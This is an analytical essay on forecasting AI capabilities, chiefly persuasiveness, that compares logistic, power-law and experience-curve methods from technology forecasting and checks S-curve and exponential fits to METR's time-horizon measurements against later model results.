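Theodore Modis, who estimates that he has fitted 15,000 to 20,000 logistic curves, defends them more strongly than most forecasters. His *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) treats logistic growth as a natural law that governs anything able to multiply while competing for a limited resource. He asks forecasters to identify a well-defined "species" and a niche of finite size. If neither is obvious, he accepts a good fit as justification, as long as the data already cover a large section of the S-curve.

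Even when the conditions hold, the forecaster must decide what to count. Modis uses Microsoft as an example. If the company is temporary, like a product, the S-curve describes its cumulative revenue, and annual revenue will eventually fall back to zero. If the company is here to stay, the curve describes annual revenue itself, which levels off. The same data on past revenue therefore lead to very different forecasts. Modis thought Microsoft was filling a niche that could already be half full, and he favoured the forecast based on cumulative revenue unless the company changed fundamentally.

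Modis agrees with Van den Bulte and Lilien about the bias. He writes that every fitting program produces a ceiling that is generally too low, and that noise makes the error worse. He compensates by fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling, which usually means giving recent data more weight.

Despite this correction, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Modis replies to his critics that he was unlucky and that the miss was within the expected error. He and a colleague had found in simulations that if the data cover half the curve and each point is uncertain by 10%, the error on the ceiling is about 20% either way, with 95% confidence. That is a reasonable defence of one forecast, but the margin assumes logistic growth, and Modis's approach gives little help in recognising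 early that growth is not logistic.

His most useful idea for AI is what he calls natural circumstances. Marketers often told him that a rival's powerful new product would ruin his forecast. He asked whether rivals had launched such products during the years covered by the data, and they always had. The curve already reflected launches like these, so another one would not invalidate it, but an event unlike any in the data, such as a nuclear war, would.

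By this reasoning, a forecast of persuasion can hold despite ordinary improvements in post-training, because developers made them throughout the period the experiments cover. The forecast would fail if a leading developer began training its largest models specifically to persuade, since the commercial models in the data probably had no such training.

### What carries over to AI

The mechanism that produces S-curves in technology adoption is missing when a social capability is plotted against compute. In the Bass model, adoption speeds up because adopters influence other people, and it slows because fewer people are left to influence. A large AI model does not become more persuasive because smaller models were persuasive. Nothing multiplies as compute increases, so Modis's first condition is not met. Persuasion could still follow an S-curve for another reason, such as small models learning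 to write competent messages, but that would need separate evidence.

Adoption also has an upper limit known in advance, the whole population or market. The agreement scale gives persuasion a similar limit of about 50 points. Such a limit can be a poor guide to the actual ceiling, as hybrid corn shows. Most of the Corn Belt reached nearly 100% adoption, but Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, expected the South to level off at 70% to 80%, and the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas at 30% to 60%. Yields in those western areas were so low and variable that hybrid seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land.

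Griliches explained much of the variation in adoption ceilings by how profitable hybrid corn seed was in each area. He had many areas to compare, and most were close to their final level. Persuasion researchers could similarly estimate a ceiling for each political issue and check whether it is lower where people hold firmer views, but they would need far more data per issue than they have now.

Separate curves might also avoid a problem that Griliches mentions in a footnote, that the sum of logistic curves is not usually logistic. The persuasion effect is an average over issues and people. Even if opinion on every issue followed a log-logistic curve in compute, the average would generally follow some other curve, so a ceiling estimated by fitting a log-logistic curve to the average could be wrong.

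Griliches warned that the ceiling is not constant, since better hybrids or a better market for corn would raise it. Better post-training could similarly raise the ceiling for AI persuasion.

Plotting persuasion against compute avoids one weakness of adoption curves driven only by time, because compute is at least a plausible cause of better persuasion. Looking back in 1998, Griliches wrote in his *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"* that he had not been entirely happy with such a curve and had also tried a model in which adoption depended directly on profitability. But his attempt to explain yearly changes in corn planting by prices and yields failed because the upward trend was so strong that it left nothing for them to explain. Compute poses a similar problem if training methods improve along with it, because a smooth curve will attribute the gains from both to compute.

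Adoption models apply directly to a different question about AI, which is how many people will talk to persuasive chatbots, because the population limits the number of users and people copy one another. *S-Curves for Trend Forecasting*, a forum post, separates patterns in how a technology spreads from patterns in how it evolves, and both affect how much opinion AI could move. The post also warns against reading an early stall as saturation, because many technologies that later spread widely stalled for a while when only a small group used them.

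If each period in the Bass example lasted a year, the share of people using such chatbots would rise about fourfold between years 3 and 7, from 12.5% to 49.7%. Under the log-linear curve, the effect of a conversation would rise by roughly 40% over four years, from 10.6 to about 15 points. The Bass coefficients are only illustrative, but with values like these, the speed of adoption would affect AI's total influence on opinion much more than the choice between persuasion curves.

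## What forecasts of falling costs and rising performance got right and wrong

Forecasting how persuasive AI will become is more like forecasting a product's cost or performance than its sales. Forecasters of cost and performance have mostly used curves without a ceiling. Researchers have tested these curves on dozens of technologies, and the cost forecasts held up fairly well, with errors that grew at a predictable rate. But output kept growing for nearly all of these technologies, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when growth stops.

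### Wright's law and Moore's law

Theodore Wright studied the cost of building aeroplanes in 1936. His law states that the cost of a unit falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

y = Bx^(−w)

Here y is the cost of one unit, x is cumulative output, and B and w are positive constants. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). With w = 0.33, a doubling cuts the cost by about 20%.

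Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, which Gordon Moore of Intel predicted would double every two years. In its general form, the cost of a technology falls by a fixed share every year:

y = Be^(−mt)

Here t is time and m is the rate of decline. Wright's law is a power law in cumulative output, and Moore's law is an exponential in time.

Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws coincide when cumulative output grows exponentially. If x = Ae^(gt), then t = ln(x/A)/g, and putting this into Moore's law gives Wright's law with

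w = m/g

This relationship holds closely for solar panels. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated that the logarithm of the price of solar modules fell by 0.121 a year while the logarithm of cumulative output rose by 0.318. The ratio is 0.38, which matches their separate estimate of w. The price therefore fell by about 11% a year, or 23% per doubling of cumulative output. Extrapolating price over time gives the same forecast as extrapolating it against cumulative output, as long as output keeps growing at the same rate.

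### Hindcasting 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared how well six laws forecast the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy sources, with yearly records covering 10 to 39 years. They used hindcasting, which meant picking a past year, fitting each law only to the data before it, and forecasting costs in later years. They measured the error as the difference between the logarithms of the actual and forecast costs, and repeated the test from other starting years.

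| Law | What cost depends on | Forecasting result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative output | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative output a year earlier | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual output | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and earlier cumulative output | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative output | Large, inconsistent errors |

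The two laws that combined two causes forecast less accurately than Wright's law. Nordhaus's law fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. They attribute its poor forecasts to overfitting, and suspect that the law by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, which also has an extra parameter, overfits too.

The remaining five laws differed little. For all of them, the square root of the error started at 0.16 to 0.19 and grew by about 0.025 a year. In terms of cost, a typical forecast was off by about 10% after one year, a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and a factor of about 3 after twenty. Predictability varied about ten times as much across technologies as across laws.

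Lafond and colleagues reached a similar result with 51 technologies. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's, even though they gave it the actual future output, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. An earlier study by Alberth had found Wright's law vastly superior. Lafond and colleagues explain that the two laws perform similarly because cumulative output grows smoothly. If annual output grows by about 10% a year with random fluctuations, the growth of cumulative output fluctuates less than a quarter as much. Cumulative output therefore grows at a nearly constant rate, and the two laws give similar forecasts.

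None of the six laws has a ceiling. The hindcasts therefore show that costs can follow a curve without a ceiling for a decade or two, but they include no comparison with S-curves.

### How errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, replaced the trend line with a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. In a random walk, an unusually bad year affects all later costs, whereas it has no lasting effect if costs scatter around a fixed line. The random-walk forecast therefore starts from the latest cost instead of from the line. Farmer and Lafond found that this gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

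The model also gives a formula for how wrong a forecast is likely to be. If the forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the variance of the error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which add up even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The second comes from error in the estimated drift. It grows with the square of the horizon and shrinks with more data, so a short record hurts long forecasts most.

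Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead and estimating each drift from only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied. Shocks in neighbouring years tend to push in the same direction, so Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this correlation, θ, and found that θ = 0.63 matched the errors well. Because they chose that value to fit the size of the errors, the match in size is not independent evidence, and the match in how the errors grow over twenty horizons is more convincing.

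They also found that using more past data reduced the errors roughly as predicted, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this.

A ten-year forecast for solar modules shows how wide the error band is. In 2013 a module cost 0.82 dollars per watt of capacity. Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes, so the central forecast for 2023 is 0.82 × e^(−1), or about 0.30 dollars. With independent shocks, the variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/33) = 0.293, which gives a standard deviation of 0.54. Because the scale is logarithmic, moving two standard deviations multiplies or divides the forecast by e^1.08, or almost 3. The table gives the band under four assumptions, treating K as known.

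| Assumptions | Standard deviation | Approximate 95% band for 2023, dollars per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Drift known exactly, independent shocks | 0.47 | 0.12 to 0.78 |
| Drift from 33 changes, independent shocks | 0.54 | 0.10 to 0.89 |
| Drift from 5 changes, independent shocks | 0.82 | 0.06 to 1.56 |
| Drift from 33 changes, correlated shocks | 0.73 | 0.07 to 1.29 |

The last row, which fits the historical errors best, gives about an 8% chance that modules would cost more in 2023 than in 2013. They sold for roughly $0.10 to $0.30 in most markets in 2023, at or below the central forecast and inside the band.

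Trend lines did worse than random walks because shocks persisted, and error bands based on a fitted persuasion curve may be too narrow for the same reason. When a developer finds a better post-training method, its later models will probably use it too, so a gain like the roughly 3 points between two versions of GPT-4o would carry over to every later model. An ordinary regression treats such a gain as scatter that will average out.

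### Solar, coal and nuclear power

Solar power is the best-known case of forecasters expecting a technology to level off too early. For years, the International Energy Agency's main scenarios showed yearly installations leveling off, while actual installations kept rising. The inflation-adjusted price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

Farmer and Lafond describe an optimistic "high renewable" scenario from the IEA that underestimated solar's growth. It had solar panels generating only 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, but their share rose from about 1% in 2015 to about 7% in 2024 and could reach 16% much sooner. Extending the exponential trend in solar use overestimated growth. Farmer and Lafond calculated that on the past trend, solar could supply 20% of all energy consumption by 2027, but at the end of 2026 its share is still well below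 a tenth. Extrapolating the price of solar worked well.

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a 2021 study that compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with those of models based on Moore's and Wright's laws. All the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs fell.

Forecasts for nuclear power erred in the opposite direction. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States rose by a factor of two or three, and for several decades expert forecasts of it were too low by a factor of about three. The price of coal fluctuated for 150 years without any long-term trend. A forecaster who knew only that solar and nuclear power were both new technologies in the 1950s would have had no reason to predict opposite cost trends for them.

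Coal-fired electricity shows how a total cost can reach a floor even while some of its components keep getting cheaper. Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of building coal plants fell until about 1980 and then began to rise. They estimate that plant construction and fuel each make up roughly 40% of the cost of electricity. If the price of coal stays flat and plants burn it no more efficiently, even free plants would cut the total by only about 40%, and the total could never fall below the cost of fuel. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) accordingly discusses the cost trends of commodities and technologies separately.

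Persuasion may have a similar structure, with people's limited reading time in place of fuel. A forecaster could check for this by separately measuring the quality of the arguments and the time people spend reading them, instead of waiting for the overall curve to bend.

### Performance that improves in steps

Costs averaged over a year tend to change gradually, but the performance of the best available product often does not. Sood and Tellis found that technologies go through long periods without improvement, followed by large jumps. For example, gas-discharge lamps stagnated for almost 20 years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. A large improvement then put gas-discharge lamps ahead again.

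Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, built this pattern into a model called Step And Wait, which forecasts the size and timing of the next jump. They tested it on 25 technologies from six markets, including lighting, computer monitors and car batteries. They held back the last five years of each record and compared the forecasts with those years. The table gives the median error in the logarithm of performance for models that used only technologies' past performance.

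| Forecast | Median error |
|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 |
| No change from the last observation | 0.24 |
| Logistic | 0.27 |
| Bass | 0.28 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 |
| Exponential | 0.45 |

Forecasting no improvement was more accurate than using any smooth curve, and the exponential, the form of Moore's law, did worst of those listed. When Sood and colleagues added other information, such as the number of competing technologies, the error fell to 0.13 for Step And Wait and 0.30 for the exponential.

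The data here differ from those in the cost studies, which helps explain the apparent contradiction. Sood and colleagues recorded the best product on sale, which stays flat until a better product arrives. They also forecast only five years ahead, and some of their technologies hardly improve in that time. Incandescent lamps improved by an average of about 12% per step, with almost 20 years between steps. Magnetic storage improved by about 42% every 15 months, so its five-year record is much closer to a smooth curve. Assuming no change should lose its advantage at longer horizons for any technology that improves quickly.

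The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a test of Moore's law in which researchers fitted it to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell inside their prediction intervals.

New AI models also come out at intervals, so the best available score for persuasiveness may stay the same for months and then rise suddenly. A curve against compute can estimate the average gain well and still be wrong about any particular date. For a forecast of the next few months, the current best model's score is a sensible baseline, and this kind of baseline beat the log-linear curve in the small test on Llama models described earlier.

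### When growth in the input slows

Wright's and Moore's laws give different forecasts once output stops growing at its old rate. For example, the growth rate of cumulative output in the solar figures from Lafond and colleagues is 0.318 a year. If that rate halved to 0.159, the price under Moore's law would still fall by about 11% a year and reach 30% of its starting level after ten years. Under Wright's law, it would fall by about 6% a year and reach 55%.

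Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data which law is right when output does not grow exponentially, because their database contains too few such technologies. Lafond and colleagues also stress that nobody has established that higher output causes costs to fall. Lower prices may lead people to buy more, which would produce the same correlation.

Output can also stop growing. While output grows at 0.318 a year, cumulative output equals about three years of current production and doubles every 2.2 years. If annual production then stayed constant, the next three doublings would take about 3, 6 and 13 years. The price would fall more and more slowly even if Wright's law held perfectly. A forecaster who tracked price only against time could mistake this slowdown for the technology reaching its limits.

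*From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 forecast of the cost of reaching orbit, finds that launch costs have closely followed Wright's law, with cumulative payload as the input. The forecast depends heavily on how fast payload grows. If payload keeps growing at 13.3% a year, its average rate since 2010, the cost per kilogram falls from about 3,800 dollars to 300 dollars in 2040. With half that growth on a logarithmic scale, the cost falls only to about 1,070 dollars. The forecast also assumes that learning continues at the faster rate that began around 2010.

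Like Wright's law, the log-linear persuasion curve ties improvement to an input rather than to time. As calculated earlier, its predicted gain would drop from 1.1 to about 0.6 points a year if the yearly growth of compute slowed from fivefold to 2.5-fold. A forecast fitted to release dates would not account for the slowdown, and after four years of slower growth it would be almost 2 points too high.

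Persuasion gains are more exposed to a slowdown than Wright's law would suggest. Cumulative output keeps growing even when factories produce at a constant rate. The persuasion studies instead measure the compute used to train a single model, so if developers stopped increasing it, the gains from scale would stop immediately, not just slow down.

The error formula can also take account of a change in the input's growth. Lafond and colleagues multiply the second term of the error variance by a factor that compares future with past growth:

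σ² × [τ + (τ²/m) × r_f²/(r_p² + s²)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, r_f and r_p are the average future and past growth rates of the input, and s is the standard deviation of past growth. If past growth was steady and future growth is half as fast, the second term falls to a quarter. In the solar example, the part in brackets falls from 13.0 to 10.8. The band narrows because the forecast depends less on the estimated slope. The formula assumes that the forecaster knows how the input will grow, so a forecast for a date has to add the uncertainty about that growth.

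By the same formula, more varied data (a larger s) make the slope easier to estimate. Output and time rise together in the cost databases, so even decades of solar data cannot separate their effects. But a developer can train small and large AI models in the same month, so comparing models in one family, such as Qwen1.5, separates the effect of size from that of newer methods.

### Which technologies get into the databases

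The cost studies probably make steady improvement look more reliable than it is. Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they found at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and output. Such records rarely exist for products that failed early. Lafond and colleagues warn that their data, taken from published examples of experience curves, probably have "a strong sample bias". They also kept only technologies whose output had grown.

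Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and maize, because their costs had not fallen significantly. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but the selection relied on each technology's whole record. A forecaster who had seen only six years of falling costs could not have known whether the technology would be kept or dropped.

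Data on AI may have a similar bias. Developers tend to release models that improve on earlier ones, and may shelve a large model that disappoints. Researchers who measure persuasion would then see only the successes, so the gain per tenfold increase in compute would look steadier than it was. Developers may also hold back models that are too capable, which could bias the data the other way. To measure either effect, researchers would need results from every model that developers trained, including unreleased ones.

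## Curves for AI capability that have since been tested by new models

Dated forecasts of AI progress stay on record even when the next model contradicts them, whereas databases of products leave out many failures. In February 2026, three researchers fitted an S-curve to a prominent measure of AI ability and concluded that growth had probably begun to slow. Their curve had a ceiling of roughly 3.4 hours, but a model released that same month scored about 12 hours. An exponential fitted to the same measure in 2025 was also too low, but it came closer. The S-curve's failure is a reason not to announce a ceiling early, but it applies only partly to persuasion, because the measure has no upper limit and involves no human listeners.

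### METR's time horizon

The measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced it partly because models were reaching the top of ordinary benchmarks more and more quickly. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people about a second and the longest 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the average time of those who succeeded set each task's length. The researchers ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes:

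probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. Requiring 80% success instead gives a much shorter horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%.

Kwa and colleagues then plotted the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date and fitted a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth over time. The horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. It rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to around 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model released in April 2025. Extending the line gave a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029.

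Kwa and colleagues found that linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly. They also considered a logistic curve, but its early part is almost identical to an exponential, and they thought it essentially impossible to predict a plateau while the data showed no sign of one. With only 12 frontier models to fit, they preferred a curve with two parameters.

Kwa and colleagues saw signs that growth had sped up. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, but the team had little confidence in a trend based on so few models. The choice of trend mattered because long forecasts depend far more on the growth rate than on the starting level. In a forecast starting from o1, an earlier OpenAI model, halving the model's measured horizon would delay the arrival of a month-long horizon by about 0.6 years, whereas halving the growth rate would delay it by 4.8 years.

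### An S-curve fitted to the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they posted the paper. They presented the curve as a plausible alternative to the exponential, not as their own forecast. The version listed for the ICML machine-learning conference has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

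The paper puts the curve's inflection point at 6 June but doesn't give its ceiling, which can be estimated from models released around that date. METR estimated a time horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released seven weeks earlier, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released five weeks later. If the curve runs between them, it was at about 1 hour 43 minutes on 6 June, and the ceiling is twice that, or roughly 3.4 hours.

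Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27.37 for their S-curve and 339.93 for METR's exponential. The units must be squared minutes, because a typical miss of 5 hours would be longer than any horizon in the data, so the typical misses are about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison is biased towards the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise exactly this error, while METR chose the exponential's parameters to minimise the error in the logarithm of the horizon.

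Measuring error in minutes instead of logarithms gives the latest models much more weight. Suppose a curve is 30% too low for both GPT-5, at 137 minutes, and GPT-4, at about 4 minutes. The two errors are equal in logarithms, but in minutes they are 41 and about 1, so after squaring, GPT-5 counts almost 1,200 times as much. Ge and colleagues' score therefore mostly measures how close each curve comes to the last few models. Their curve also has one more parameter, and they tested it only on the data used to fit it. They acknowledge that these problems make the comparison unfair.

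The data Ge and colleagues used also stopped just before a jump in time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as added on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on their paper. *How to game the METR plot* gives the model's horizon as about 4 hours 49 minutes, above the estimated ceiling. That result alone wouldn't have shown that the ceiling was too low, since its 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

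### Why stacked S-curves look exponential

Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation for past growth. They argue that AI ability is a product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve. If σ is the logistic function with a ceiling of 1, their simplified model is

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

where x is time, k is the number of technologies and α is the gap between their inflection points. Well before its inflection point, each factor grows exponentially at a rate of 1. With three technologies 4 units of time apart, the product grows at a rate of about 2.9 halfway to the first inflection point and 2.0 between the first and the second. It grows at 1.0 between the second and the third, and at 0.1 soon after the third. The product keeps growing as long as at least one factor still is, so a chart gives little warning before the last one flattens.

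According to the May 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, three or four generations of aircraft engine each improved and then reached their limits, and the speed record stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour when nobody had reason to pay for another generation.

In the simplified model, growth slows every time one technology matures. METR's data show growth speeding up. The version that Ge and colleagues fitted can speed up for a while, because it multiplies a base ability by a term for reasoning, the step-by-step problem-solving that developers began to train explicitly in 2024:

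horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattened.

In this model, continued growth depends on another technology arriving after reasoning. Ge and colleagues accept that the fitted curve can't be used to predict whether one will, and they leave that question to people who know the field.

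### What later models scored

The first test came within weeks. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even its lower end was above the S-curve's ceiling. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

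The table compares these measurements with three curves. Two are exponentials that start from o3's 1 hour 32 minutes and use the growth rates that Kwa and colleagues estimated in 2025.

| Curve | Early February 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve with the estimated ceiling | Under 3.4 hours | Under 3.4 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 207 days | 4.1 hours | 11 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 143 days | 6.4 hours | 26 hours |
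| METR's measurements | About 12 hours | Up to 27 hours |

All three curves were too low in February. By November the S-curve was too low by a factor of about eight and the slower exponential by about two and a half, while the faster exponential was almost exactly right, partly by luck. Starting the curves from o3 also makes the exponentials look better, because o3 was already above the long-run trend.

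The S-curve had an inflection point near the present and a ceiling not far above the latest data, the same error that Sandberg and colleagues found in early fits. The product model did no better than METR's exponential on Claude Opus 4.6, since their forecasts for February were close. The November data show no plateau in reasoning either, although five months is a short time to see one.

METR changed its task set between the forecasts and the tests. Most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks. It removed flawed tasks at the same time, and its estimates of recent growth became much faster, according to *METR Time Horizons*. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with this set. The November report used much longer and more open-ended tasks, according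 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 12-hour and 27-hour figures therefore come from different tests, and those two numbers alone aren't enough to calculate a growth rate.

Errors in the human times matter less to the comparison. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in them could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that changed every model's horizon by the same factor would have shifted the S-curve's ceiling and the newer measurements together.

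Some forecasts have also been too high. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back on arguments for very fast progress that might have meant an 8-hour horizon by that month. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative, but the November figure of 27 hours is close to the original median.

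An Astral Codex Ten post argues that someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. If the trend in AI began in 2019 and has run for seven years, the chance that it ends within two more years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. The rule is a useful default, but its result depends on what the forecaster counts as the same trend. If reasoning models began a new trend in September 2024, it had run for about 1.6 years when the post appeared, and the chance rises to about 55%.

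### Curves that grow faster than an exponential

Some forecasters expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially instead of levelling off. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI able to do every task an expert can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so if developers ever build one, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, relied on such a curve. The group's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains that it begins with METR's straight line on a logarithmic axis. The scenario then assumes that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

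Curves with shrinking doubling times are very sensitive to how quickly the doublings shorten. Suppose the next doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months, whether today's horizon is one minute or one week. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, the total is 80 months. A few years of noisy measurements can't distinguish 5% from 10%.

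The existing data can't establish that growth is super-exponential at all. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to METR's results, with these average dates for reaching a horizon of one month and one of 125 years:

| Shape of growth | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law (faster than exponential here) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
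| Quadratic (faster than exponential) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The four shapes fitted about equally well. Their expected log predictive densities, the leave-one-out score that Hackenburg and colleagues used for conversations, differed by at most about 6 points. The persuasion researchers also had trouble telling curves apart, but they had far fewer observations per model.

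A single change of slope could also explain the recent speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of AI capability began rising faster around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow again once developers spend a large share of their compute on the new kind of training used for these models. If the slope changed only once, extrapolating with a steadily steepening curve would forecast far too much growth.

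*AI 2027* has a mixed record. A commenter on tdo's post calculated that the scenario's curve implied an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025, whereas GPT-5 reached 25 minutes that August. By November 2026, however, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI had sped up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, an acceleration 5 months ahead of their scenario. The chance of this was less than 4% in their more recent model, even under its most aggressive settings.

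*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the scenario with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the scenario's horizons were more than 110 times as long as the companies' figures. Some difference in length is unsurprising, because real work is messier than a test suite. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicted. The faster-than-exponential curve may describe the pace of research at one company while overstating what models can do with ordinary work.

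### Training loss and benchmark scores

AI's best-measured curves are for training loss, a model's error in predicting text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used the formula with a floor, E, that Mlodozeniec and Frei later studied. A floor makes sense because no model can predict text perfectly. A pure power law falls towards zero, so it must eventually fail, as Kaplan and colleagues recognised.

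The next table shows how long two such curves can stay close as compute grows. The first row uses the coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues published, including a floor of 1.69, and starts with a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. Parameters and tokens then grow by the same factor. The second row is a pure power law that matches the first row's values at 1 and 100 times the starting compute, so it is not the exact law from 2020.

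| Compute, relative to the start | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with a floor | 2.58 | 2.32 | 2.13 | 1.91 | 1.80 |
| Power law | 2.58 | 2.35 | 2.13 | 1.76 | 1.46 |

The curves differ by about 1% over the first hundredfold increase. After a millionfold increase, the power law is well below the other formula's minimum value.

The two laws differ on how developers should use extra compute. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of it should go to more parameters, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and data should grow equally fast. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier model trained with about as much compute but with 280 billion parameters and far less data. The earlier law had closely fitted the models it was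 based on, most of them much smaller, but it was a poor guide to dividing compute between parameters and data at this larger scale.

Loss doesn't directly measure useful skills, so forecasters have to connect it to benchmark scores. One method is to predict loss from compute, then the score from loss. In December 2025, researchers at Apple reported that a power law fitted directly between compute and benchmark performance extrapolated more reliably. This may be partly because each step of the two-step method adds its own error. The persuasion studies already use a direct method, and the Apple result gives a modest reason to keep it instead of forecasting persuasion through an intermediate score such as task completion.

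Training many models at many sizes is expensive, so Ruan and colleagues derived their observational scaling laws from about 100 public models. They found that a few underlying abilities account for most of the differences in benchmark scores, and that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. They could predict from simpler benchmarks how well models such as GPT-4 would act as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. Persuasion researchers could likewise plot persuasiveness against benchmark ability instead of compute. They would then not have to guess the compute of commercial models, but they would need a separate forecast of benchmark ability.

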